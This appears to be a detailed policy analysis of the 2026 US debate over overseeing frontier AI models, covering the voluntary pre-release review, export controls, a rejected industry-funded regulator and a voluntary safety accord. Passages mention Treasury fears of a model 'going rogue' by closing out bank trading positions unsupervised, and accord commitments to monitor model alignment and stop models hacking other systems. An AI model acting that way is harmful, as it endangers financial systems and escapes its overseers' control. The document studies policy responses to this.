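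The shorter window becomes a problem when companies submit models at the same time. If all six arrived on the same day, each would get four people for 30 days, or 120 person-days of work instead of 360. Some tasks also take the same amount of time no matter how many people work on them.

A narrow threshold would help the reviewers more than a long window. If only one of the six models counted as covered, all 24 people could spend the full 30 days on it, giving it 720 person-days of work. In Ferren and Nguyen, *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the process "exhausts the limited talent available" if the definition is too broad, but that dangerous models escape evaluation if it is too narrow.

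The thirty days also don't cover the whole process. Chilson, whom the LessWrong post quoted at length, noticed that the order sets no firm deadline for telling a developer whether its model is covered, or for the government to give its views on who should be a trusted partner. An overworked office could therefore delay a model for months, even with no power to forbid its release. The developer could legally release the model without waiting, but it might be afraid to.

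### Two models held back

The agencies had until 1 August to design the test and the review. The government restricted two companies' models before then.

The June export controls, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, seem to support Sacks's argument. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that a company now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* described the controls as the compulsory preclearance that the order had disclaimed, with even less process than the voluntary review. The controls were not strictly preclearance, because Anthropic had already released Fable, but a company that can lose its product three days after launch may well decide to ask for permission first.

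The voluntary review could not have become the export controls, because it did not exist yet. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) noted that Lutnick acted before the agencies could have had their testing process running. He also did not need the order to act. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found at least a plausible legal framework behind the controls but complained that the letter set no standards.

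Sacks defended the controls. In Rozenshtein's summary, he called them a last resort after Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw Fable. He therefore accepted a forced withdrawal with no published criteria, weeks after helping to stop a voluntary review because it might become compulsory.

The treatment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is better evidence for his prediction. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that in late June Cairncross's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

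Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI agreed to stagger the rollout of its most powerful model, shared the names of customers with the government, and received feedback on them. The order lets the government help choose trusted partners, but it does not address when a model may be released to the public. Quartz (2026) therefore had good reason to say that the arrangement went beyond the voluntary framework.

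OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The company hoped to work out a repeatable process under the June order instead.

On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light after more testing by CAISI. OpenAI announced that night that it would launch the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the limited preview began. A White House official disputed the source's description, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and pointing to the disclaimer in the June order.

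The official was right about the law, but OpenAI behaved much as a company that needed a licence would have. It kept technical experts in Washington in case officials had questions, and it delayed a wide release that it would have preferred to make immediately. OpenAI had also just seen Anthropic lose two models after refusing a request. Fear of the same outcome probably doesn't fully explain OpenAI's behaviour, because Axios' source said the company had begun working with the administration on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models.

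### The argument for settled rules

Frazier and Rozenshtein had made a different prediction in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, a week before Trump signed. They admitted that a voluntary programme could become the template for a mandatory one, but argued that scrapping the order would not keep the government out of AI. They predicted that officials would still get access to models through back channels, on terms they set case by case. After a serious attack, a White House under pressure would then improvise "indiscriminate and panicked" rules, much harsher than the careful ones that people could contest now.

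Much of what they had feared happened in June, even without an attack. GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities, according to Axios' source, yet OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received an export order, and neither company could look up the criteria. The White House had also reportedly limited access to Mythos in the spring, before any order existed, so officials did not need a voluntary review to start controlling releases. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said publicly that the country had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos.

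Their argument has a weakness, because Trump had already signed the order when this happened. They could reply that the agencies had not yet built the process. But section 5 would leave Lutnick's export powers unchanged even after they did. Officials would have fewer reasons to improvise, though they still could.

Ball gave the best reply. He had called the informal system "opaque and essentially lawless", and he and Frazier had earlier proposed a short pre-release testing period, but he still thought the order was a mistake. In remarks quoted by the LessWrong post, he said it was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime". The threshold would be classified and most laboratory staff have no security clearance, so researchers might not know whether the model they were training was covered. He also asked what the intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model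 safer.

Ball's objection to the secrecy is strong because it uses Frazier and Rozenshtein's own standard. They wanted rules people could contest, and nobody can contest a threshold they are not allowed to read. But the objection applies to this particular review, and officials could meet much of it without giving up testing. Samuel Hammond, a colleague of Ball's who worried less about a licence, suggested that CAISI run the reviews. The NSA would keep a private set of test questions, and anyone could submit a model to be scored against them.

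A licensing system written by Congress might restrain officials more than the voluntary review does, if it included published standards and a right of appeal. Amodei had asked for something like this days before the export controls. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein also concluded that Congress would have to write the framework.

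By early July, Sacks was partly right about the result, since leading developers could not count on releasing their best models without the government's agreement. Frazier and Rozenshtein explained the cause better, because officials had used older powers and informal requests before the review that Sacks opposed was in place.

### What would settle it

Companies' participation cannot show whether the review is voluntary in practice, because they would hand over their models whether they were willing or afraid to refuse. Matthew Ferren, Nguyen's co-author, expected developers to take part, if only to prevent stricter rules later.

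A refusal would be much more informative, whether a company declined the review or released a covered model after 30 days despite officials' remaining objections. Sacks's fear would look exaggerated if the government then did nothing. If it responded with export controls or stopped buying the company's products, the review would be a licence in practice. The LessWrong post cited the procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman for the view that a company that wants federal business will need to take part. Anthropic would be a poor test case because of its feud with the Pentagon, so the refusal would have to come from a company on good terms with the White House.

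Frazier and Rozenshtein predict that settled rules reduce improvisation, which can be tested by comparing how officials acted before and after the framework was ready. If the prediction is right, officials should have made fewer one-off demands afterward and treated similar models alike. If they kept restricting models outside the framework at the same rate, the order would have added a second system of control without replacing the first.

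## The near-daily meetings and the plan for an industry-funded regulator

After Sacks's call in May, Wiles and Bessent began meeting other officials almost daily to plan guardrails for AI, and the Journal reported that they were still meeting in mid-September. Over those months, agencies finished the testing framework that the June order had called for. Officials also drafted another order to create a regulator funded by AI companies, but Trump decided against creating one.

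### Who met, and about what

There were about 80 working days between the cancelled signing and the Journal's article, so "almost daily" implies dozens of meetings. Reporters have established little about any one of them. The Daily Beast, retelling the Journal's story, named Wiles and Bessent and described the others only as officials and aides worried about a lack of safeguards. It also said that Cairncross had joined the two in pushing Trump towards stronger oversight, but this doesn't establish that he attended the meetings. The best-documented meeting was on 1 June, just before Trump approved the June order, but it may not belong to the series, since Sacks took part by phone.

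Some Treasury staff probably attended too. WIRED reported in July that Luke Pettit, the assistant secretary for financial institutions, had become the department's point person on AI. He worked with Sam Corcos, Treasury's chief information officer, to carry out Bessent's plans. But WIRED did not report that either man attended the meetings.

WIRED's description of the White House that month is hard to reconcile with a group that had met nearly every day since May. It found little coordination between agencies, and Bessent, Lutnick and Cairncross each took their proposals to Wiles separately. Bessent had played "virtually no role" in the June restrictions on Anthropic and became more involved in AI policy afterwards, ahead of a visit by China's president, Xi Jinping. Both accounts could be right if the meetings were for officials who already wanted more oversight, rather than for settling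 differences between departments. The meetings may also have become more frequent over the summer.

The Journal's summary line, as the Hindustan Times printed it, described the subject of the meetings only as "potential guardrails". WIRED's sources said that by July the Treasury was focused on AI "going rogue". They said it feared a model could crash the economy by closing out a bank's trading positions or getting into sensitive information, even by accident. Unlike the danger Bessent had raised with the bankers in April, this one needs no attacker, so a test of how well a model can hack would not necessarily detect it. Officials would also have to find out how the model behaves unsupervised, which might help explain why some of them wanted a regulator with a wider remit than the June order's review.

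Published accounts do not establish who set the agenda, which ideas the group rejected, or how closely Trump followed its work.

### The August framework

In early August, around the June order's deadline for designing the test and the review, the administration called in executives from the largest developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to tell them the result. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a reprint of a New York Times article, has the fullest description. The government would check that new models could not help someone make biological weapons and could not break into classified American systems or the communications networks that control nuclear weapons.

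The June order's test measured only cyber capability and did not cover biological weapons. If the Times is right, officials had widened the review within two months, without a new order from Trump. They would not have needed much legal authority to do this as long as companies could still refuse.

It is less clear whether companies could refuse. The Times wrote that new models "would be reviewed", which sounds compulsory, but the same article wrongly said the May draft had required companies to submit their models. Its wording is therefore weak evidence that the August framework was stricter than the order it was based on.

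The administration did not publish the framework. Tucker (2026) wrote about "secret safety measures" in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, for Defense One, and reported that lawmakers had attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". Two days later, Government Executive ran his report as *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* and noted in a summary that many details remained confidential. At the start of September, Curi reported that the White House had still not released the framework.

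This secrecy favored the companies whose executives had attended the meetings. A smaller developer planning its first very capable model would have had to guess or ask what the government would test for.

The review exempted open models. A senior executive at a company that officials had briefed told the Times that this made no sense, because open models can be just as dangerous. The executive may well have worked for a company that competes with open models, but the objection is sound. Anthropic was able to switch Fable 5 off in June and add filters before bringing it back. A developer that has released a model's weights cannot recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. The period before release therefore matters more for an open model than for a closed one.

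The exemption is harder to explain for American models than for Chinese ones, whose developers would have had little reason to hand them to the US government anyway. But several officials wanted more American open-weight models. Bessent had told Wiles and others that the United States and its allies would lose the race to China unless they developed their own open-weight models faster, according to a person WIRED described as familiar with his thinking. Lutnick had considered incentives for American laboratories to build them.

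Sacks had a different reason to protect open models. In a July post quoted in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), he wrote that the leading closed laboratories were "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue" and that they wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. People who disagreed about nearly everything else in the review could therefore all have accepted the exemption, though no report has established who asked for it.

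### Hassabis's proposal and the FINRA model

Demis Hassabis, a Nobel laureate who co-founded Google DeepMind, published an essay in July proposing a new American standards body for AI that would deal with cybersecurity threats and other risks from advanced models. A government official told Business Insider that Hassabis also briefed White House officials on the idea over the summer, according to 凤凰网's *消息称扎克伯格与特朗普通话 反对建立全国AI监管机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report.

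His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms and the about 630,000 registered representatives who sell securities for them. The firms fund FINRA through membership fees, and some have seats on its board. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA and reviews changes to its rules. These details come from 张's article *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, and from 凤凰网.

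FINRA can enforce its rules because federal law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join it. Its staff inspect the firms' records and investigate complaints. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm that breaks the rules, and an expelled firm generally has to stop doing business with the public. A firm can appeal any of these penalties to the SEC and then to a federal court.

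Under the White House's version, an independent body would test advanced AI models for risks before developers deployed them widely. *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the Journal's reporting, added that the industry would fund the body and that it would set safety standards for high-risk models.

FINRA is an imperfect precedent for the AI body. It mostly regulates how brokers behave and has little role in approving new investment products before they go on sale. The AI body would mainly have examined products, which made it more like the drug-style approval Hassett had suggested in the spring, except that the industry would run it.

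Supporters argued that such a body could hire enough technical experts to do the testing and could apply one standard to every company, 张 reported. CAISI had few staff, and an organisation funded by AI companies could offer salaries closer to theirs. A common standard might also have prevented a repeat of June, when the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI very differently.

Over the summer, officials turned the plan that Bessent had helped develop into a draft executive order and circulated it inside the administration. Two people who had seen the draft said it called for a self-regulatory organisation for companies that produce state-of-the-art models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

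An executive order could not have given this organisation FINRA's powers. Congress required brokers to join FINRA, but it has passed no law requiring AI companies to join a similar body, and a president cannot impose that requirement alone. The order could have invited companies to set up the organisation and told agencies to cooperate with it. To pressure companies that stayed out, officials would have had to use their existing powers, perhaps by buying AI only from members. If the regulator was meant to be mandatory, as 张 described it, the administration would probably have needed Congress to act eventually.

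Few people endorsed the plan publicly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote approvingly of the idea on X in July, but Anthropic declined to give an official position when asked, and OpenAI and Google did not respond. According to 张, no leading AI company had publicly supported or opposed the plan by early September. 정 reported that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were calling for stronger safeguards, but that does not necessarily mean they supported this regulator.

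### The case against the regulator

In an August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that he wanted the government and AI companies to work closely together, but he warned that delaying a new model for just one month would "add significant risk to American leadership" in the race with China, as quoted in Tech Times UK's *Zuckerberg Privately Warned Trump on AI Regulation* (2026). The article's headline attributes the "even a month" warning to a private call with Trump, but its text attributes the line to the essay.

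This argument, like Sacks's argument about the lead over China, overstates the harm if developers keep working on their next model during the wait. It is stronger if the regulator has to test every new model and cannot keep up. Sacks compared the proposal to a Department of Motor Vehicles for AI, with models waiting in line for inspection. If that line keeps growing, each model waits longer than the last, and the delays accumulate.

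Zuckerberg's argument also implies, perhaps unintentionally, that the June order Trump had already signed was a significant risk, because it allowed a review of up to 30 days. He could answer that companies were free to decline that review.

Zuckerberg, Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also told Trump that the regulator could concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *젠슨황·저커버그·머스크, 트럼프 설득해 AI규제기구 무산* (권, 2026), another Korean summary of the Journal's reporting. 정 wrote that they also objected to how the regulator would be composed and run, and preferred to keep the existing rules.

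The comparison with FINRA supports them here. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, so it is difficult for any three to dominate it. Perhaps half a dozen American companies build state-of-the-art models, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might make up half the membership of an AI regulator. If fees depended on revenue, as some of FINRA's do, those three would also pay most of them. They employ many of the people who know how to test such models. Without breaking any rule, they could steer the regulator towards standards that matched what they already did. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic could easily meet a requirement to release models in stages through a company's own servers, but it would make open-weight models nearly impossible.

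The three executives had commercial reasons to object. Meta and Musk's companies compete with the three laboratories, while Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and does better with many customers than with a few powerful ones. But Hassabis had a similar conflict of interest, since his employer would be a leading member of the body he was proposing.

A strong supervisor would resolve much of the objection. The SEC can reject a FINRA rule that protects big firms from small ones, and FINRA's board includes people from outside the industry. An AI regulator would have needed an equivalent to the SEC, and no existing agency plainly fits. CAISI was small, and giving the role to the security agencies would have revived the argument over secrecy. Unless the draft order solved this problem, the opponents were right to worry about regulatory capture, even if they overstated the harm of a short delay.

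In a 21 August episode of his podcast, Sacks instead proposed a voluntary ratings system modelled on that of the Motion Picture Association, the film industry's trade group. He argued that the association's standards had prevented more intrusive government regulation of films. He also said he believed Musk supported the proposal. Musk did not respond to a request for comment.

A rating on an AI model might help a business choose a safe product, just as film ratings help parents decide what their children should watch. But it would not stop a criminal from using a model that was good at hacking, and might even help the criminal find one. Sacks's system therefore would not have done what Bessent wanted a review to do. By September the White House was considering both designs. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that industry would run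 either of them.

### How the plan failed

Officials prepared more carefully than they had in May. In mid-August they briefed Trump on the plan, and separately briefed Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump therefore heard about it first from his own staff, whereas in May he may not have looked closely at the draft until Sacks called him. Meta also learned of the plan while there was still time to oppose it.

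Trump and Zuckerberg spoke by phone in the week of 17 August. Two anonymous people gave Business Insider different accounts of the call. A senior White House official with direct knowledge of the call said that Zuckerberg opposed the regulator. The other person said that Trump had placed the call and that Zuckerberg did not ask Trump to change his position. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) repeated this second account, in which Zuckerberg argued that whoever ran the regulator should share Trump's light-touch approach.

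Both accounts could be true. Someone who dislikes a proposal but expects it to go ahead might well focus on who gets appointed, and a regulator led by people who dislike regulation would probably not delay many models. Meta declined to comment.

The draft order stalled in late August, The Information reported. Sacks kept up public pressure at the beginning of September, telling ministers from the G20 group of large economies in a virtual address that there was already "a thicket of laws that apply to AI" and that he opposed a new regulatory body. Before the summit, a White House official had told Reuters that the United States would press other members not to create new AI regulators. Announcing one at home a few weeks later would have been awkward for Trump. The proposal was still under consideration on 4 September, when news of Zuckerberg's call came out.

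Musk and Huang also made their case to Trump. 정 wrote in an article of 18 September that the three executives had each met Trump separately "in recent weeks", which could mean any time from about mid-August. Trump had reason to listen to all three. Musk had put at least $250 million into Trump's 2024 campaign, and Huang had persuaded him in July 2025 to let Nvidia resume some chip sales to China.

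According to The Daily Beast, Trump decided against the regulator on the three men's advice. 권 also credited them with blocking it. 정 was more cautious, writing only that the administration did not pursue the idea after they raised their concerns. All three articles retell the Journal's report, so they count as one source. No date has been reported for the decision, but it probably came between 4 September and 16 September, when the Journal's article appeared.

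The executives' advice was probably important but may not have been decisive. The order had already stalled in August, possibly before Musk or Huang spoke to Trump, and Sacks had been arguing against it all along. Trump also already disliked regulation. A surprise call cannot explain the outcome this time, because his staff had briefed him and he had weeks to consider the plan.

### The posts of 14 September

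On Monday 14 September Trump attacked AI safety warnings in three posts on Truth Social. He wrote that "The claim that 'AI is going to take over the World' is a Hoax" (Raw Story, *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse*, 2026). He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Schwartz, *Trump Says AI Doesn’t Need More Guardrails*, the Journal, 2026). ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) summarised this as a claim that Trump himself was a sufficient guardrail.

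Trump, apparently puzzled that some AI companies wanted rules, asked why their leaders were calling for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He likened the warnings to the allegations behind his first-term impeachments. Basu (2026) wrote in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump had recast the safety debate in personal terms. Trump also said there was a conspiracy against data centres, which were becoming a problem for Republicans before the midterm elections. Schwartz cited a March Gallup poll in which nearly half of respondents strongly opposed building AI data centres in their area.

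Trump's posts did not really address Bessent's concern, since someone can think that AI will never take over the world and still worry that criminals will use it to break into a bank. Trump left the June order in force and reportedly considered existing tools sufficient to manage the industry. But he had just told the public that AI needed no guardrail except himself, so he could hardly announce even a weak new regulator that month.

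### What the meetings had changed by mid-September

The officials' clearest success came in the first two weeks. The Arms Control Association identified two directives that signalled a more cautious policy, the June order and a national security memorandum of 6 June. Trump issued both within 16 days of the cancelled signing. He would probably not have signed the June order when he did without Wiles and Bessent's work in late May. There is less reason to think the meetings led to the memorandum, which also aimed to speed up the security agencies' adoption of AI.

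The June order required the agencies to produce the August framework, so it would have existed without the daily meetings. The group may still have influenced its contents. The most likely example is the addition of biological weapons, since someone had to decide to go beyond the order's text, but no report connects that decision with the meetings. Trump turned down the regulator, the group's most ambitious known project.

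By mid-September, more than three months of meetings since the June directives had neither produced a further order that Trump was willing to sign nor settled the dispute among his officials. In October he set up a task force to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*). The meetings may have had a less visible effect, such as protecting the framework from officials who wanted it weaker.

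Dated drafts would be the best evidence. If an early version of the framework covered only hacking and a later one added biological weapons, notes from the meetings in between might show who proposed the change. An options memo marked with Trump's decision would show whether the group's ideas reached him as the group intended.

White House records normally stay closed for at least five years after a president leaves office. Bessent's calendar may come out sooner, because the Treasury is subject to the Freedom of Information Act, and it would at least confirm how often he met Wiles and who else attended. Congress could also ask him under oath what the meetings decided. Cairncross may be a more forthcoming witness, since he lost his job in November and no longer has a position in the administration to protect.

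## Which side's policy the White House adopted after September 2026

After Trump rejected the industry-funded regulator, his officials could either build up a permanent body with its own staff and published rules to oversee AI developers, or keep making agreements with the companies as problems came up. Between late September and early December they relied on agreements. These covered more of the dangers that worried Bessent's department than the June order had, but companies remained free to refuse, as Sacks wanted.

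### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House. Six companies signed a four-point safety plan called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, which later reports list as SpaceX, another Musk company. Amazon and Microsoft are not on the list, although Microsoft had a testing agreement with CAISI.

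The companies promised to adopt controls that monitor each model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it does what its developers intend. They would give the employees who oversee models enough authority to keep the models from hacking into other systems. Outsiders would evaluate the companies' work, and an independent committee of each company's board would review progress reports on the controls.

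The accord covers the danger of a model "going rogue", which the Treasury feared and the June order largely missed. A company that monitors how its models behave is more likely to notice if one does.

Duball attributed the pressure for an agreement partly to a series of AI security incidents and partly to developers who wanted to slow down. On the day of the meeting, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored security concerns from its staff months before the Hugging Face intrusion. If the report is right, the promise to give oversight staff more authority addressed a real weakness.

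Two weeks earlier, Trump had called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. He also rejected Amodei's recent proposal that the industry slow down and accept outside safety inspectors, according to Raw Story's summary of a New York Times article. The accord then included outside evaluation, but it lets the companies choose their own evaluators and does not ask anyone to pause. The lack of a pause may explain the change, because people in the administration said Trump was mainly afraid that a pause in AI-driven growth would bring down the wider economy, according to the same summary.

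It has no enforcement mechanism either. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He said of people who misuse AI, "we are going to nab them", and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. That threat might deter some criminals, but Bessent had wanted to find software flaws before anyone could use them in an attack.

Zuckerberg, who had opposed the regulator in August, told reporters that the accord was "a start". He had to give up little under it, since it imposed no wait before a release and created no new body that his competitors could dominate. Amodei sounded less satisfied, saying that AI had "very real risks" and that the means of dealing with them were "still under discussion".

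Outside reactions depended on what people compared the accord with. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, wrote in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the accord was in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but left questions unanswered.

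Pascal is right that a promise is weaker than a law, but Congress was not close to passing a law. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that progress in the technology had made the House's earlier AI proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Trump also still opposed federal legislation. In September, the likely alternatives to the accord were another executive order or no action.

Trump signed an executive order that day, but it dealt with terminology, replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). CAISI later became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

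### Clayton's task force

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the force would coordinate federal work on AI and consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. It would answer to Trump and Wiles.

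The Super Intelligence Force's three vice chairs are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Bessent and Vance are also members, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The group includes a leading advocate of review, one of the Pentagon's hawks, and a vice president whose staff had reportedly helped the industry in May.

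Clayton was new to the dispute, as his confirmation hearing was in mid-July, two months after Trump cancelled the signing. He had chaired the SEC, which supervises FINRA, during Trump's first term, so he knew the system that officials had used as a model for the rejected regulator. His appointment also gave the intelligence agencies a more prominent role, but the task force's announced duties did not amount to the testing centre that Cairncross's office had reportedly proposed in the spring.

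The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, at its first official meeting. This started a 120-day period for answering questions about how the government should handle AI, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The period ends on 12 February 2027 if counted from that day. Such a short mandate suits an advisory group better than a regulator, which would need more time than that to hire its testers.

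The members also agreed to commission a report on AI risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The report will cover three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and the control and accountability of models.

Sacks, who doubted in June that an AI catastrophe was imminent, co-chairs that council. In May he had to phone the president to stop a policy he disliked, but he now helps lead the body that will tell the task force how serious the risks are. Other members may disagree with him, but officials who want stricter rules will find it harder to get them if the council plays down the danger in its report.

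### The December deadlines

The accord set no dates, but on 3 December, about nine weeks after the signing, the task force and representatives of the six companies met and agreed on some. Stan (2026) listed these dates from a White House statement in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

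Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". That seems fair, because in January anyone can ask OpenAI or Meta who its auditor is, and a company that has not hired one will have to admit it or avoid the question. Before December, the company could have said it was still working on hiring one.

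The arrangement resembles how American companies prepare their financial accounts. A company listed on a US stock exchange needs internal controls over its accounts, an outside auditor, and a board committee of independent directors to oversee the audit. It pays the auditor itself, as the AI companies will. The system works reasonably well because the auditor compares the accounts with standards the company did not write, and regulators can punish the company and the auditor.

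The AI auditors will have neither advantage at first. Companies are to hire them a month before the internal standards are due, and will write those standards themselves. IT之家, a Chinese technology site that summarised Semafor's report, added that the accord's signatories had not fully defined the "key areas" the controls must monitor. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its own rules even if those rules were too weak to prevent a serious accident.

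Stan also noted that the auditors have no deadline. The published commitments do not require a company to release the findings or delay a model that fails. The board committee might insist on a delay, and its members could face awkward questions if they had ignored a bad audit. This gives the companies some incentive to take the audits seriously, but much less than a regulator could.

An audit of a developer's safety controls would also not give banks extra time to patch their software, which was Bessent's original concern. Banks still depend on the June order's voluntary review, and on developers choosing to give trusted partners early access, to get that time.

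### CAISI and the White House

CAISI was the government's most obvious candidate for a permanent AI testing body, but its position got worse during the autumn. On 8 November an Associated Press investigation, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Two former government officials who knew about the discussions told the AP this anonymously, to protect people who still worked there. The AP did not name the office, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

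Critics worried that the White House might politicise decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and bioweapons, or soften findings that the industry disliked. Others told the AP that staff closer to the president might get more attention and money. CAISI gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

CAISI was never fully independent, since its officials already answered to Lutnick. An informal channel to the White House is still a problem because it makes instructions harder to trace. If a tester finds that a model is dangerous and a White House aide asks for milder wording in a phone call outside the normal chain of command, Congress may never learn of the request.

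Publishing the tests would be a good safeguard because outside experts could compare the evidence with what officials said about it. But CAISI stopped publishing in June and had not resumed by November. There is therefore stronger evidence of its secrecy than of political interference, for which the AP had no example. Together, the two changes mean the public would probably not find out if interference happened.

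CAISI also lacked a permanent leader. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of CAISI's parent institute has since run it on an acting basis. So a permanent institution does not guarantee steady oversight either, at least when officials can severely underfund it and leave its top job empty. Supporters of agreements with companies could argue that the accord had achieved more in nine weeks than CAISI had, though those who preferred institutions could answer that nobody had given CAISI a fair chance.

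The government may soon need CAISI's expertise. When the AP published its story, the administration had not said how it would check whether companies kept their promises. The companies had December deadlines, but someone in the government must still be able to judge whether an auditor's work is good.

### After Wiles

Republicans did badly in the midterm elections, and on 6 November Trump announced that Wiles would move to another role. He chose Stephen Miller, best known for his hard line on immigration, to succeed her, according to *Under the bus* (2026), an AFP report in New Vision.

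The Times had found in September that no single official was in charge of coordinating AI policy, and that several White House officials working on AI security had left in recent months. The Information instead described Wiles as the official in charge of AI. Both accounts may be right, because her authority was informal. The departments brought her their proposals because Trump listened to her, and no order had put her in charge.

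In December The Information wrote that the White House was trying to fill a "void" on AI and cyber policy after the staff changes. Wiles's formal duties were easy to pass on. The task force reports to the chief of staff, so Miller presumably took over that responsibility when he got the job. Clayton had become the main organiser of talks with the companies. It is less clear who can now settle a quarrel between two cabinet secretaries about AI, as Wiles did before she left.

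Miller's views on AI oversight are hard to judge. His reported push to remove Cairncross suggests he cared about cybersecurity, or at least about who ran it, but does not show whether he wants developers to submit their models for testing.

The December meeting is some evidence that the policy could survive without Wiles. The task force got its dates about a month after Trump announced her move, with Clayton, his three vice chairs and Kratsios attending. But these were modest commitments that companies had already accepted in principle, so the meeting was an easier test than a request they resisted would have been.

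Bessent kept his job and his seat on the task force, but he was openly feuding with Lutnick by mid-November. He rebuked the Commerce Department on CNBC for failing to blacklist Megaspeed, a company accused of moving Nvidia chips to China. The scandal had already led Jensen Huang to resign as Nvidia's chief executive, less than two months after Nvidia signed the accord. Trump said one of the two secretaries "wants to be friendly with China" and the other wanted "a blow-up". He did not say which was which, and he denied planning to fire Lutnick. A White House spokesman told AFP that all agencies were "in lockstep".

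The quarrel was mainly about chips, but it could affect the oversight of models because Bessent's department runs the clearinghouse and Lutnick's runs export controls and CAISI. In July, the two had taken their competing AI proposals to the same person.

After Cairncross's removal in November, an acting cyber director ran his office. Sacks ended the autumn in a better position than Bessent or Cairncross because he had no department to defend and could shape his council's report.

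### What each camp got

Trump's public remarks softened a little after his September posts against guardrails. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The accord fits both statements because companies adopt guardrails voluntarily under it.

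| Who | What they wanted | What they had by early December | What is binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bessent and Wiles | An early look at new models, and later a permanent regulator | The June order's review, the August framework and the accord, but no regulator | The June order binds agencies; companies may decline the review |
| Sacks | No licence, short delays and no new regulator | All three on paper, and a part in the report on AI risks | No new duties for companies |
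| Hegseth and Michael | Limits on who can use the most dangerous models | A June memo on protecting models from foreign adversaries, and a vice chairmanship for Michael | The memo binds agencies; nothing in the accord limits who may use a model |
| Lutnick's department | Model testing by CAISI | Testing agreements, but a weaker CAISI with informal ties to the White House | The agreements are voluntary; export controls can bind companies |
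| Bannon and his allies | Compulsory testing and government approval | Neither | Nothing |

Sacks got more of what he had asked for than anyone else in the dispute. He may not have caused this, since Trump already disliked regulation and the chief executives of several large companies had argued for the same result. But the Times described Sacks as especially influential on Trump's thinking about AI and the economy.

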